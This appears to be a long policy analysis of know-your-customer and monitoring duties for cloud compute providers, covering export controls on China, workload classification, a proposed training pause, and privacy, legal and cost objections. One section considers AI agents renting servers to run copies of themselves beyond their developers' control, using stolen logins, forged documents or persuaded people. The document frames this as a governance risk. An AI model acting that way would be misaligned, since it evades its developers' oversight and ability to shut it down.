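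CSET thought BIS had already dealt with the most worrying route, which was renting from Chinese cloud companies with data centres abroad. Chinese developers would be most comfortable with these providers, but in October 2023 BIS had extended the chip controls to companies headquartered in China, even when they operated elsewhere. CSET had seen little public evidence that Chinese developers were using American clouds to train frontier models. Chinese law restricted the transfer of important data out of the country, and organisations doing military work were especially unlikely to put their data on American servers, where US intelligence might access it. If that is right, a ban on renting would mostly affect commercial developers, although the official purpose of the controls was to slow China's military modernisation.

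A ban would also have drawbacks. The Indian company Yotta had ordered 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for delivery by July 2024 and planned to order another 16,000, and exports to India did not need a licence. By Heim and Egan's figures, 16,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six months. A Chinese developer turned away by Amazon might therefore be able to rent from Yotta instead, if Yotta had enough chips free. CSET also warned that the United States would lose a way to learn about China's progress. If Chinese developers kept using American clouds, the government could require providers to report how much computing power those developers used.

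This assessment reflected conditions in early 2024. CSET said that Chinese demand for foreign computing might grow if the best chips outside China pulled further ahead of those inside, which was the aim of the export controls. The case for restricting rentals would therefore get stronger as the controls became more effective.

### Shenzhen University and the tender documents

Seven months later, Reuters found state-linked Chinese institutions doing what CSET had seen little sign of, though mostly on a small scale. *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (Baptista, Potkin and Freifeld, 2024) reviewed more than 50 tender documents from public Chinese databases and found that at least 11 organisations had sought restricted American technology or cloud services. Four had named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider.

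Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an AWS account with access to Nvidia A100 and H100 chips, according to a March 2024 tender document. It bought the account through a Chinese intermediary, Yunda Technology, for an unspecified project. The United States banned exports of both chips to China. AWS told Baptista and colleagues that it complied with all applicable US laws, and they confirmed that providing this access did not violate any US regulation.

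The sum was tiny by the standards of frontier AI. At $5 per chip-hour, the price Heim and Egan used for an H100, $28,000 rents an eight-chip server for about a month. Training a model on the scale of GPT-4 would cost roughly 2,500 times as much. The older A100 was cheaper. Reuters' *List of Chinese entities who have turned to the cloud* includes another university in Shenzhen that paid almost the same amount for four months' use of an eight-chip A100 server.

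In a much larger request on the same list, an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China asked to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips in all. A Chinese company won the contract in April 2024. In May, the Commerce Department put the university on the Entity List for acquiring American quantum computing technology that could help China's military and for its involvement in developing China's nuclear programme. Reuters could not establish which cloud company supplied the chips.

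This example suggests that Heim and Egan's threshold was too high for export control. Each A100 can perform about 3 × 10^14 operations per second, so at 40 percent utilisation 4,000 of them would need more than six years to reach 10^26 operations. Under their proposal, a university on the Entity List could have rented the cluster from an American provider for years without triggering the prohibition. Commerce would have seen the rental only as part of a regional total. A high threshold makes sense if the danger is a frontier model, but someone designing weapons or running a surveillance system may need far less computing power.

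Tender documents do not prove that the buyer used restricted chips. One vocational college in Fujian described its purchase as giving access to clusters of more than 4,000 A100s, but AWS told Reuters that most of the contract was for skills training and that the small cloud portion used no restricted chips. Some other buyers wanted finished models such as Anthropic's Claude, which a restriction on renting chips would not necessarily cover. The documents are also a poor measure of total Chinese demand, because they come from state-linked institutions that publish their purchases. A private AI company negotiating with a foreign data centre would not normally post a tender.

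### From watching customers to refusing them

A Commerce Department spokesperson told Baptista and colleagues, for their Reuters investigation, that the department was seeking more resources to strengthen controls on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 partly closed this remote-access loophole, but BIS did not enforce the rule and announced in May that it would withdraw it. National Law Review then judged that the loophole had reopened.

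By 2026 the debate in Washington was mostly about how to restrict access. In January, the House voted 369 to 22 to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let export controls cover remote use, eeNews Europe reported. In its brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy supported giving BIS clear authority and wanted the Senate version to cover more kinds of cloud service. In June, Representatives Gottheimer and Moolenaar introduced another bill against renting restricted chips to adversaries (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*, 2026). Tan (2026) argued in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that if the United States keeps trying to deny China frontier AI, it will eventually have to restrict cloud access in some form.

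In November 2026, BIS then issued a rule requiring a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents, according to Legal 500. The rule does not call rented computing an export. Schneider and colleagues had suggested something similar in 2023, when they proposed that the United States could attach conditions to chips bought by Chinese cloud companies abroad if those companies would not screen their customers.

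The purpose of KYC changed along with the policy. Egan and Heim had offered it largely as an alternative to a ban, because a government that could see who was using large amounts of computing power would not need to exclude a whole country. In spring 2026, a visiting fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in *Closing the Remote Access Loop* (Issues in Science and Technology) that a restriction would require KYC. The fellow reasoned that if the Remote Access Security Act became law, providers would have to verify who their customers were to make sure they were not serving forbidden ones. CSET had reached much the same conclusion in 2023 while advising against a country-wide restriction.

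The fellow used Shenzhen University as the main example and said the rental came to light only because journalists searched Chinese procurement records. The case is a good example of how little the government knew, but it is weaker evidence that KYC would have stopped the rental, because the university bought its account through Yunda Technology. A check on the direct customer would have identified Yunda, and AWS would have learned about the university only if Yunda had to identify its own customers and did so truthfully. The check would also have had to apply to a $28,000 account, far below the level at which Egan and Heim wanted providers to start asking for company documents and lists of owners.

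## The case for making cloud providers intermediaries of AI regulation

A provider can use identity checks to learn who is renting its chips, but a regulator may also want to know how customers are using them. A properly registered company with well-documented owners could still hide a frontier training run from the government or skip a legally required safety test. In February and March 2024, two papers with several authors in common proposed that compute providers help detect and stop such violations, with identity checks as one part of a much larger role.

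Heim and colleagues compared the proposed role for cloud providers with that of airlines, which governments already require to keep passenger records, verify identities and refuse to let some people board. Using a private company as a "regulatory intermediary" makes sense if it already deals with the people the government wants to regulate. In AI, officials often had to rely on what developers reported about themselves, and Heim and colleagues thought developers had growing reasons to obscure their results. Each compute provider typically serves several developers, and far fewer companies can supply the compute for frontier training than can run a bank.

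### Where KYC fits among the tools for governing compute

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, February 2024) covers computing power in general and argues that governments can control chips more easily than the other things a developer needs. Chips are physical objects that somebody can count and withhold, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy. Large clusters are also hard to hide because they use a great deal of electricity, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. The paper groups possible policies by whether they would help a government see who is developing advanced AI (visibility), influence who gets the chips (allocation) or make developers follow rules (enforcement).

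The main purpose of KYC is to show governments who is using AI compute. A government can know where the chips are without knowing who uses them, because a few cloud companies own most of the data centres outside China that can train large models, and rent them out. Customer checks and reports of large-scale use would identify these users. They would also help after an accident. If investigators traced a harmful output to a particular model, regulators could have the provider shut it down and identify whoever had deployed it. Sastry and colleagues compare this with websites that sell illegal drugs, where the people responsible often remain anonymous and the best available remedy is to shut down the servers.

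Allocation includes subsidies for researchers, export controls and much more ambitious ideas such as a "compute reserve", in which governments would buy most or all of the leading AI chips and control how quickly developers could get them. The reserve could refuse to sell or lease large numbers of chips to customers it had not vetted, so it would need something like KYC. Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because officials have to know in advance which customers will use the chips well.

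Enforcement through a cloud provider can be more precise, since the provider controls access the whole time. For example, a developer might have to submit audit results before deploying a model widely, and could lose access later if it broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues want regulators to set these conditions, because a provider makes money by granting access and would be tempted to grant too much.

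The paper is a survey of options, and its 19 authors, several of them at OpenAI, disagreed about which were desirable, if any. They also warned that a regulator that collected every developer's computing records through reporting would know a great deal about frontier AI, which would make it an unusually attractive target for spies. An official who left to work for an AI company could also take valuable knowledge along. Such information could help other companies or countries build the kind of model the regulator was worried about.

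### The four jobs of a compute provider

In March, Heim and colleagues described the role in more detail, assigning providers four jobs: security, record keeping, verification and enforcement.

Security has the least to do with KYC, because a provider needs to know very little about a customer's project to protect it. The provider guards the building, keeps the hardware up to date and separates customers from one another, while each customer protects its own software and accounts. Security matters for AI regulation because someone who steals a finished model avoids any identity check on training. Heim and colleagues thought that a careful customer of a security-conscious provider was safe from most opportunistic attackers, but that the usual measures were "almost certainly inadequate" against state-backed hackers. They recommended higher standards for any provider that could host frontier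 training and left government and industry to decide what those standards should be.

Providers already keep most of the necessary records for billing, and they share some of the data with other companies to detect fraud. Heim and colleagues therefore rate record keeping as highly feasible. The records would help governments track demand for computing power, connect large-scale use to a legal entity and investigate incidents. Providers would keep most of the detail to themselves unless the authorities had legal grounds to request it, although a large training run might require an automatic report.

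Reliably linking an account to a real person or company remains unsolved. Website operators already claimed to use neural networks to make convincing photos of fake identity cards, and Heim and colleagues expected that similar tools could forge business documents.

Verification means comparing what customers say with what they do. Suppose a developer claims it used its chips to train several small models, none above the reporting threshold. The provider could check whether the pattern of use fits this claim and refer the case to the regulator if it does not. Before opening a large cluster to a customer, the provider could also ask for proof that the customer had notified the government. Heim and colleagues suggest occasional spot checks for less risky activities and continuous monitoring for riskier ones.

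They thought a provider could probably verify the identity of its few frontier-scale customers and could certainly estimate how much computing power each had used. They added that the provider should also record how fast each customer computes. Reaching a threshold of 10^26 operations in 90 days takes about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. If a developer moves to a new provider every 30 days, each provider sees a third of the total, but each can tell that the customer is computing fast enough to cross the threshold within three months.

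A provider could not check which data a developer had trained on, or whether it had run a particular safety test, without reading the developer's code or data. Confidential computing, which normally prevents the provider from seeing a customer's work, might eventually allow such checks without that access. Chips such as the H100 have a protected area, known as a trusted execution environment, which lets customers choose what to reveal about the work inside it. A developer could use it to prove to the provider that it had run a test, while revealing nothing else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use.

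A provider could enforce rules by slowing or pausing a customer's work, or by closing the account. Heim and colleagues consider this highly feasible, since providers control their own hardware and routinely revoke access. Stopping one particular model is much harder. If a model began to spread like a computer worm, the provider could not distinguish it from the customer's other work without seeing the code or data.

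Providers also lacked the legal authority to enforce most rules. The US cloud rule proposed in January 2024 would have let the government cut off foreign customers with a record of cyberattacks. It gave no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might cause harm later, and it did not apply to American developers. Heim and colleagues wanted formal rules on when a developer may use computing power on a large scale, along with a process for appeals.

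Many leading developers also lack an independent compute provider. Google trained models in its own data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic had close financial ties to Microsoft and Amazon. Heim and colleagues admit that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both gain from rapid progress. They suggest direct inspections, whistleblower schemes, licences for providers and perhaps antitrust limits on the closest partnerships. This seems to be the weakest part of the proposal, because providers are likely to be least independent of the developers who train the largest models. Government inspectors would then have to do much of the work that providers were supposed to do for them.

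### Telling training from other work

Most of what a provider could verify depends on whether it can recognise a training run from the outside, a task Heim and colleagues call workload classification. The simplest method is to look at what the customer orders. In 2024, a customer who asked for tens of thousands of AI chips on a very fast network was much more likely than other customers to be planning a large training run.

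To make finer distinctions, the provider can measure how the machines behave. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected such measurements to make their services run better. The table shows the main signs and how easily a customer could disguise them.

| What the provider measures | What it suggests | How easily a customer could disguise it |
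|---|---|---|
| Chips and networking ordered, and hours used | Whether a large training run is possible | Hardly at all |
| Power use over time | The amount of work, and perhaps whether it is training or inference | Possible, but at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between and within servers | Training follows set patterns, depending on how the developer divides the work among chips | Possible, but perhaps at a substantial cost |
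| How busy the chips are | Fairly constant in training, usually variable in inference | Possible, but perhaps at a substantial cost |
| Number formats used in calculations | Low precision is common in AI and rare in most scientific computing | Possible, at a moderate cost |
| Changes to the model's weights in memory | Training keeps changing the weights | Difficult, but providers could not yet measure this |

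The provider would first list the few types of cluster it offers that can train a frontier model efficiently. It would run known workloads on them and use the measurements to set thresholds or train a classifier. Any customer who wanted one of these clusters would go through an identity check and declare what the cluster was for. The provider would then compare the declaration with the measurements and investigate unclear cases. It could ignore its other customers, who are the vast majority.

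Some evidence suggested that this could work. Researchers at MIT had published measurements from more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips, and classifiers trained on this data could tell ten model architectures apart with 95 percent accuracy. Other researchers had reached similar accuracy on supercomputer workloads, some of them using only power consumption. But the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few hardware set-ups, so real customers' jobs would probably be harder to classify.

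Heim and colleagues also warn that a 5 percent error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent company to the government. Suppose 1,000 customers rent clusters large enough to check, and ten of them are training frontier models. A classifier that is wrong 5 percent of the time would probably catch nine or ten of them, but it would also flag about 50 of the others, so roughly five in six alarms would be false. Follow-up investigation is therefore essential and would take skilled staff who can ask customers about their work.

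A customer who wants to hide a training run can use unusual number formats or deliberately inefficient algorithms. On a run that costs tens of millions of dollars, the wasted computing power might cost more than complying with the rules. Heim and colleagues expected this to discourage many developers, though probably not those with a strong criminal or political motive.

The signs of a large training run can also change without any intent to deceive. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepMind research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual network capacity between chips, with similar results. The paper treats this as a problem for proposals to limit how many chips can work together. It is also a problem for classification, because heavy traffic between servers was one of those signs. Providers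 would have to keep retesting their classification methods as developers changed how they train models.

### KYC as part of a pause on AI training

Al Ramiah and colleagues want customer checks to support a more drastic measure, an international "pause button" that could halt all training above a compute threshold. Their paper was written mostly by independent researchers, with a co-author from the campaign group PauseAI. They argue that tests for dangerous capabilities cannot find dangers that nobody has thought of, so governments should be able to act before a model exists, based on computing power, which they can measure in advance. An expert panel would revise the threshold regularly and could lower it if a new model matched an older one's performance using less compute.

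Cloud providers would ask any customer above the threshold for proof of identity, a description of the project and confirmation that it met safety rules. They would compare names with American and United Nations sanctions lists, log all use and refuse large amounts of computing power to anyone unverified. Regulators would inspect the logs and could impose fines, bans or criminal penalties. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that governments can enforce such duties, citing the $1.3 billion penalty that the US Treasury imposed on TD Bank in 2024 for failures in its customer checks.

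In a complete pause, the customer's identity would matter less than the amount of computing power used. If nobody may train above the limit, the provider mainly has to count operations and stop a run before it exceeds the limit. Identity checks would still help the provider notice that one developer was behind several accounts, and they would be necessary if the regulator granted exceptions to approved developers.

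KYC also cannot stop a company that owns its chips, because no provider can refuse it service. Al Ramiah and colleagues therefore combine customer checks with a global register of chip production, a record of who owns each chip, export controls and production quotas. They also want chips that stop working after a set number of operations. The most secure version would need tamper-proof hardware and several years of research. A simpler version would use updates to the chips' built-in software and, they think, could be ready within a year, but a well-funded developer might be able to tamper with it. For the next few years, a pause would probably depend heavily on customer checks and inspections, and on governments willing to order it. Al Ramiah and colleagues say they do not assume governments are willing.

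### KYC for cloud companies as critical infrastructure

Ramzanali, a technology policy researcher at Vanderbilt University, approached the subject from competition policy. His article *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2026) argues that the government must regulate cloud infrastructure so that more companies can compete and innovate. An earlier, longer report, *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), identifies five failures in the cloud market, according to Vanderbilt Law School: concentration, companies that control several stages of production, the advantages of very large conglomerates, opaque prices and the high cost of switching providers. For example, Amazon charges customers to move data out of its cloud but not to move it in, as Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* explains.

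Ramzanali connects this to national security in two ways. Government agencies, including the Defense Department, and critical infrastructure operators depend on the same few cloud companies, so trouble at one company could spread through many sectors. Developers also build frontier AI in the cloud, which makes it important in the competition with China. A visiting fellow who replied to him in Issues in Science and Technology describes Ramzanali's KYC proposal as a duty to verify who is using the infrastructure and report this to federal authorities. The fellow accepts that providers probably already know something about their largest customers, but considers this informal knowledge a poor substitute for regular verification and reporting.

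On this view, cloud companies, like power companies, owe the public certain duties because so much depends on them. Heim and colleagues had made a similar comparison when they suggested licensing compute providers like the operators of other critical infrastructure. The argument does not depend on a forecast about dangerous models, which may make it easier for some legislators to accept. But it gives less guidance on which customers to check, since storing a hospital's records and hosting a frontier training run are both reasons to call the cloud critical.

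The two proposals could conflict. Heim and colleagues want to use cloud companies as intermediaries partly because there are few of them, while Ramzanali considers this concentration a market failure. If his reforms brought in many new providers, regulators would have more companies to supervise, and developers could split a project among more of them. The checks could also reduce competition. Heim and colleagues concede that new duties might keep smaller providers out of the market, although they expect a limited effect if the rules cover only very large customers.

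### AI agents that rent computing power for themselves

Nearly all of these proposals assume that the customer is a company or a person. The exception is a 2023 footnote in which Egan and Heim ask providers to rule out AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent that could rent servers might run copies of itself where its developer could not switch them off. If every account belongs to a legal entity, the authorities can at least hold somebody responsible.

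Checking that a customer is a legal entity would stop an agent that applied in its own name, but it would do little against one that used its developer's account, because the developer is a genuine customer. An agent could also steal someone's login, forge documents or persuade a person to open the account. The fake identity documents that worried Heim and colleagues would be a bigger problem here than with frontier developers, because a provider can investigate a few very large customers at length but not everyone who rents a server.

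The main difficulty is scale, because running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. A server with eight H100s at 40 percent utilisation would need about 1,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, so an agent that rented one would stay far below the threshold for a frontier training run. A rule against such rentals would have to cover small accounts, as the 2021 order on hackers did, so it could not exempt ordinary customers the way the frontier proposals do.

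Some of the provider's other functions might help more than the identity check. Heim and colleagues suggested that rules for deployed models could depend partly on how much a system can do without supervision and how much internet access it has. A provider could also close a suspicious account without knowing who was behind it, just as authorities can shut down an anonymous drug market. But someone would first have to notice the agent, and a rented server running a language model probably looks much the same from the outside whether a person or an agent ordered it.

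## The objection from privacy and constitutional rights

The more a government expects of compute providers, the more they have to know about their customers. Civil-liberties groups and some lawyers think this would create a surveillance system. They predict that providers will keep identity files on large numbers of people who have done nothing wrong, that officials will get those files without a warrant, and that people who need to publish anonymously will lose a place to do it. They also predict that the government will press providers to inspect customers' work, even if it is encrypted, because officials can learn little from a name about whether a customer is doing something dangerous.

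Proponents reply that providers can limit checks to identity and billing totals, that a high threshold would exempt ordinary users, and that banks already run similar checks. How strong these replies are depends heavily on which version a government adopts.

### Identity files on ordinary customers

The rule that BIS proposed in January 2024 covered hackers as well as AI training, and providers would have had to find out which of their customers were foreign. In its comment on the rule, the Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a digital rights group, argued that this would also affect Americans, because few documents prove that someone is a citizen or permanent resident. A passport or green card does, but a driver's licence does not, because foreign visitors can get one too. BIS would have allowed other methods without saying what they were, so a provider that expected an audit would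 tend to ask customers, including journalists and dissidents, for a passport and keep a copy.

Providers would have had to keep foreign customers' names and payment details, and the time and internet address of every access, for two years after the account closed or was last used. The Center for Democracy & Technology called this disproportionate because it applied to every foreign customer, and warned that the files would attract the kind of hackers the rule was meant to stop. It asked BIS to make providers destroy Americans' documents promptly after checking them. The Global Network Initiative, which works on free expression and privacy, added in *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) that governments would probably order providers to hand the files over. It feared harm to civil society organisations around the world.

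The rule would also make it harder to host material anonymously. The Consumer Choice Center's *Overbearing KYC Identity Requirements for Cloud Providers Put Consumers at Risk* called it a threat to online free speech. The International Center for Law & Economics, commenting on the 2021 advance notice, pointed out that courts cannot enforce the law against people they cannot find, but also acknowledged that the US Constitution has long protected anonymous speech. The rule would probably burden law-abiding dissidents more than criminals, who can use stolen cards or forged documents to avoid giving their real names.

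A high threshold answers most of this objection if the checks are only for frontier safety. Only companies spending tens of millions of dollars on chips would go through Egan and Heim's full check, and they seldom need to be anonymous. But Egan and Heim also proposed a lighter check for cloud customers in general, regardless of the threshold. Catching hackers, or small rentals like Shenzhen University's, would also require a much lower threshold, which could subject ordinary users to the checks.

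The Institute for Security and Technology was working on an alternative, under which providers that ran approved programmes to deter abuse might not have to identify their customers. Providers would not need copies of passports, but they would presumably have to monitor customers more closely, and a privacy-minded customer might not prefer that to showing identification.

### Sending customer records to the government

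Several commenters raised a more specific legal objection based on the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act forbids companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services" from giving the government information about their customers without a subpoena, court order or warrant. Narrow exceptions apply, for example if the customer consents or someone's life is in danger.

Under the proposed rule, a provider that learned of a foreign customer training certain large models would have had 15 days to report the customer's name, address and means of payment, along with details of the training run. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, argued that the Act appears to prohibit such reports. Salgado had run Google's law enforcement and information security team, and Litt had been the top lawyer at the Office of the Director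 of National Intelligence. BIS was relying on a general emergency powers law from the 1970s, which would not normally override a later and more specific statute. The proposal did not mention the conflict. Trade associations also raised it in a joint letter published by CCIA (2024) and a comment from SIIA (2024).

This is a serious problem for the "identity, not content" reply, because the Act protects identity. A provider that reports only names and payment details avoids most of the constitutional difficulties discussed below but still seems to break the statute. Congress could write an exception, or providers could keep the records and hand them over only under subpoena, since the Center for Democracy & Technology accepted that keeping them did not violate the Act. Regional totals like those Heim and Egan proposed might also be lawful, because they would not name anyone.

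Banks report to the government under a law that Congress passed for that purpose. Their example is a good reason to ask Congress for a similar law on compute providers, but it does not show that an agency can create a reporting duty by itself.

### When monitoring becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches by the government. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, analyzes how the amendment would apply to cloud customers.

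Lu first asks whether the provider is acting for the government. A private company can look through a customer's files without violating the Fourth Amendment, unless it does so as the government's agent. The closest precedents involve images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online companies to report such images when they find them, but not to look for them. Partly for that reason, a federal appeals court held in *United States v. Miller* (2020) that Google was not a government agent. Lu thinks the 2024 proposal would have passed the same test, because it covered only training runs the provider already knew about. A duty to search customers' data for dangerous models would probably fail it, because the large providers do not publicly run such searches now and could hardly claim to be doing so for business reasons.

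Heim and colleagues cite laws on child abuse images as a precedent for regulating compute providers, and describe these laws as imposing duties to detect and report. In the United States, the precedent supports only the duty to report.

If automated monitoring flags a training run and no employee reviews it, officials may need a warrant to open the customer's data, because they may learn more than the provider knew. Appeals courts disagree about whether a warrant is needed in the child abuse cases, and according to The American Spectator's *What Google Finds, the Government Sees*, a ruling in March 2026 deepened the split.

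Lu next considers whether customers can reasonably expect privacy. She compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing in a foreign language, which does not stop the police from translating it. Lu finds this unconvincing because an encryption key shuts other people out, while a foreign language only makes the text harder to understand. She also notes that the Supreme Court has since given digital data more protection, though courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud.

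Under the third-party doctrine, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to the numbers a person dials, which the phone company records for its own business, but distinguished them from the conversation. Lu concludes by analogy that the Fourth Amendment probably does not protect records of how much compute a customer bought and used, but does protect encrypted training data. Customers might lose that protection by agreeing to terms of service that allow searches. However, Amazon, Microsoft and Google all tell customers that they control their own data, and none explicitly says in its terms that it will monitor content for the police.

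The Supreme Court limited the doctrine further after Lu's article appeared. In *Chatrie v. United States*, it held 6–3 that police conduct a search when they use a geofence warrant to obtain location data for phones near a given place (WilmerHale, *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud*, 2026). Justice Kagan wrote that people do not give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do", even if they opted into Google's location history (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

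The case was about location, and a developer negotiating for 25,000 chips is not doing something ordinary and hard to avoid, so Lu's conclusion about chip-hours probably still holds. The proposed log of when and from which internet address each customer connected looks more vulnerable because it comes closer to a record of someone's movements, although several appeals courts had earlier refused to protect internet addresses. Lu also does not distinguish Americans from foreigners, who generally have weaker constitutional protection when they are abroad.

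### When a report becomes compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as restrict it. The government can still require a business to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu thinks a report of a customer's name, or of the time and size of a training run, would meet this test. The billing records covered by the third-party doctrine also pass because providers already collect them, although the doctrine plays no direct part in the test. Courts might apply a stricter test to a report on whether a model could help with cyberattacks, because the provider would have to give an opinion.

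Lu's boldest claim is that the government cannot force a provider to write software that decrypts its customers' data. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, and this code would contradict the provider's privacy promises. The government would have to show that the demand was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Lu thinks a back door into everyone's data would fail this test, since only a small fraction of the data concerns large AI models and a determined customer could add separate encryption.

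No court has decided whether forcing a company to write code for a back door violates the First Amendment. Apple argued that it does in 2016, when the FBI demanded software to unlock a gunman's iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the court could rule. Some scholars argue that encryption code is purely functional and therefore not speech. Lu answers that a cloud company's encryption expresses its public position on privacy. This argument may be too broad, because it would let any company protect a product from regulation by advertising how it works. The Fourth Amendment is probably a stronger basis for opposing a back door.

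The table summarises how Lu's analysis applies to different duties.

| What the provider must do | Fourth Amendment | First Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Report names and payment details | Probably no protection | Probably allowed |
| Report chip-hours and the time of a training run | Probably no protection | Probably allowed |
| Judge whether a model could be used maliciously | A problem if the provider must search customer data | Stricter test likely |
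| Inspect encrypted data or models | Probably a search | May be too burdensome |
| Build a way around encryption | Probably a search when the provider uses it | Probably unconstitutional |

Lu would allow the duties in the first two rows, preferably limited to certain companies and to objectively defined measurements. She also supports technology that lets customers prove they are following the rules without revealing anything else. She admits that this approach has a drawback for regulators, because the information easiest to collect may not show which models are dangerous.

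### Where "identity, not content" breaks down

A provider needs only a customer's name and chip-hours to comply with a rule to identify anyone who uses more than a set amount of compute, but it needs more information if the rule depends on what the customer is making.

The reporting duty in the 2024 proposal applied to models with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". The Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the duty could cover almost any generative model, since the definition of these capabilities included producing disinformation. The trade associations said in their CCIA letter that providers did not readily have the information the rule required. BIS planned to publish technical conditions later, and a simple threshold such as 10^26 operations would have removed most of the uncertainty about which models were covered.

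The November 2026 export rule brought the difficulty back. It exempts certain commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media, but Legal 500 notes that the exemption does not cover systems with generative models. Under the same rule, a supplier may need a licence if a data centre's customers use it to train models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). To tell whether the exemption or the licence requirement applies, the data centre's operator has to ask what the customer is running and who will receive the model, because a name and a bill don't show this. The operator must then either trust the answers or find a way to check them.

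Confidential computing hides a customer's work even from the provider, which makes it harder to check what the customer is doing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all sell it, and Google promotes its version for AI work. Lu points out that a provider might be unable to comply with an inspection rule without building new decryption tools. The provider could still do the basic check of verifying the customer's identity and counting chip-hours. A government could ban confidential computing for the largest training runs, but that would remove a defence against theft, which Heim and colleagues want providers to make harder.

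People who favour narrow monitoring do not always agree on what counts as content. In *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024) suggest that software built into chips should record only limited information, such as snapshots of the model's weights or whether a run passes a compute threshold, and not the training data. But the weights are the finished product, and many developers would guard them at least as closely as their data. Bernabei and colleagues also ask who would do the verifying and how the verifiers would keep the information secure.

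### What proponents changed

*Governing Through the Cloud* came out in March 2024, a month before the civil-liberties groups filed their comments, and anticipated part of their objection. Heim and colleagues based their methods on "non-confidential information" that providers mostly have already. They called balancing privacy and risk a "critical challenge" and wanted more research on methods that address both. The higher threshold that Heim and Egan had adopted in December 2023 also meant that fewer customers would face a full check.

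In other ways the proposals became more intrusive. Heim and colleagues added continuous monitoring of riskier activities and wanted to cover American developers, who have the strongest constitutional claims.

Their plan to recognise training runs from power use and network traffic falls between Lu's categories. The provider would be measuring its own equipment, which suggests that the Fourth Amendment does not protect the measurements. But the measurements are meant to show what a customer is doing inside a system the customer may have encrypted. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Supreme Court held that police had searched a house by measuring its heat from outside. A cloud customer could try the same argument, although the court relied mainly on the special protection of the home, and a data centre belongs to the provider.

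## The objection from cost, lost business and evasion

Cloud companies objected that the identity checks in the rule BIS proposed in January 2024 would cost a great deal and send customers to foreign competitors, while doing little to stop anyone dangerous. Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, reported Amazon's warning that customers might move to foreign providers or to less secure machines on their own premises. Friedman also reported that BIS received nearly 500 comments on the rule.

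The companies were writing about a rule aimed at hackers that also required reports on AI training. Their arguments are strong against checking every cloud account but much weaker against checking the few customers who train frontier models. At least one trade association made this distinction itself.

### Accounts that have nothing to do with AI

The proposed rule covered any service on which customers can run software that is "not predefined", including services on which nobody could train a frontier model. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which represents web hosts, data centres and domain registrars, feared that the definition could include a blogging platform or an online folder of family photos. BIS also meant to cover content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, and "proxy services", which might include the virtual private networks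 (VPNs) people use to keep their browsing private.

According to the Coalition, the Motion Picture Association had argued in 2022 for an even broader reading that covered domain registration, online advertising and payment processing. BSA (2024), a software trade association whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, wanted BIS to state explicitly that the rule excluded finished applications and platforms built around the provider's own software tools.

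BIS expected each provider to check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year. The Coalition replied that the web has nearly 200 million live sites, so the real number would be "many orders of magnitude" higher. That is probably an exaggeration, because most sites do not open a new account with an American company every year. BIS thought the rule might reach almost 2,000 firms if it counted resellers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Proposes Rule to Address Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). If a tenth of the sites opened a new account each year, each firm would still have about 10,000 to check on average, ten times BIS's upper figure.

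The proposed rule would also have required providers to make sure that their foreign resellers ran their own identity checks, and to close a reseller's account if there was evidence that it was not making a good-faith effort to prevent abuse. BSA said providers cannot see what happens inside a reseller's business and so cannot judge its good faith. The Coalition added that a reseller's customer list is one of its most valuable assets. Sharing the list with the provider would reveal the reseller's customers to a potential competitor.

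### What the checks would cost

BIS estimated in the Federal Register (2024) that the rule would cost a total of between $270,672 and $171.7 million a year. The top of this range is more than 600 times the bottom, mainly because BIS did not know how many firms and accounts the rule would cover. The lower figure assumes about 25 core providers, or roughly $11,000 each. BIS also estimated the government's own costs at $409,200, but the factors it lists multiply to about $1.02 million.

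The Coalition thought BIS had badly underestimated the work. It compared BIS's estimate with a 2022 survey of banks by Fenergo, which sells them KYC software, and with an estimate from one of the Coalition's members.

| Item | Federal Register | Internet Infrastructure Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one customer | 20 minutes, about $39 | 31 to 210 days and $500 to $4,500 for a bank's review |
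| Setting up the programme | About two weeks of a manager's time | At least a year of engineering and more than $1 million at a smaller company |
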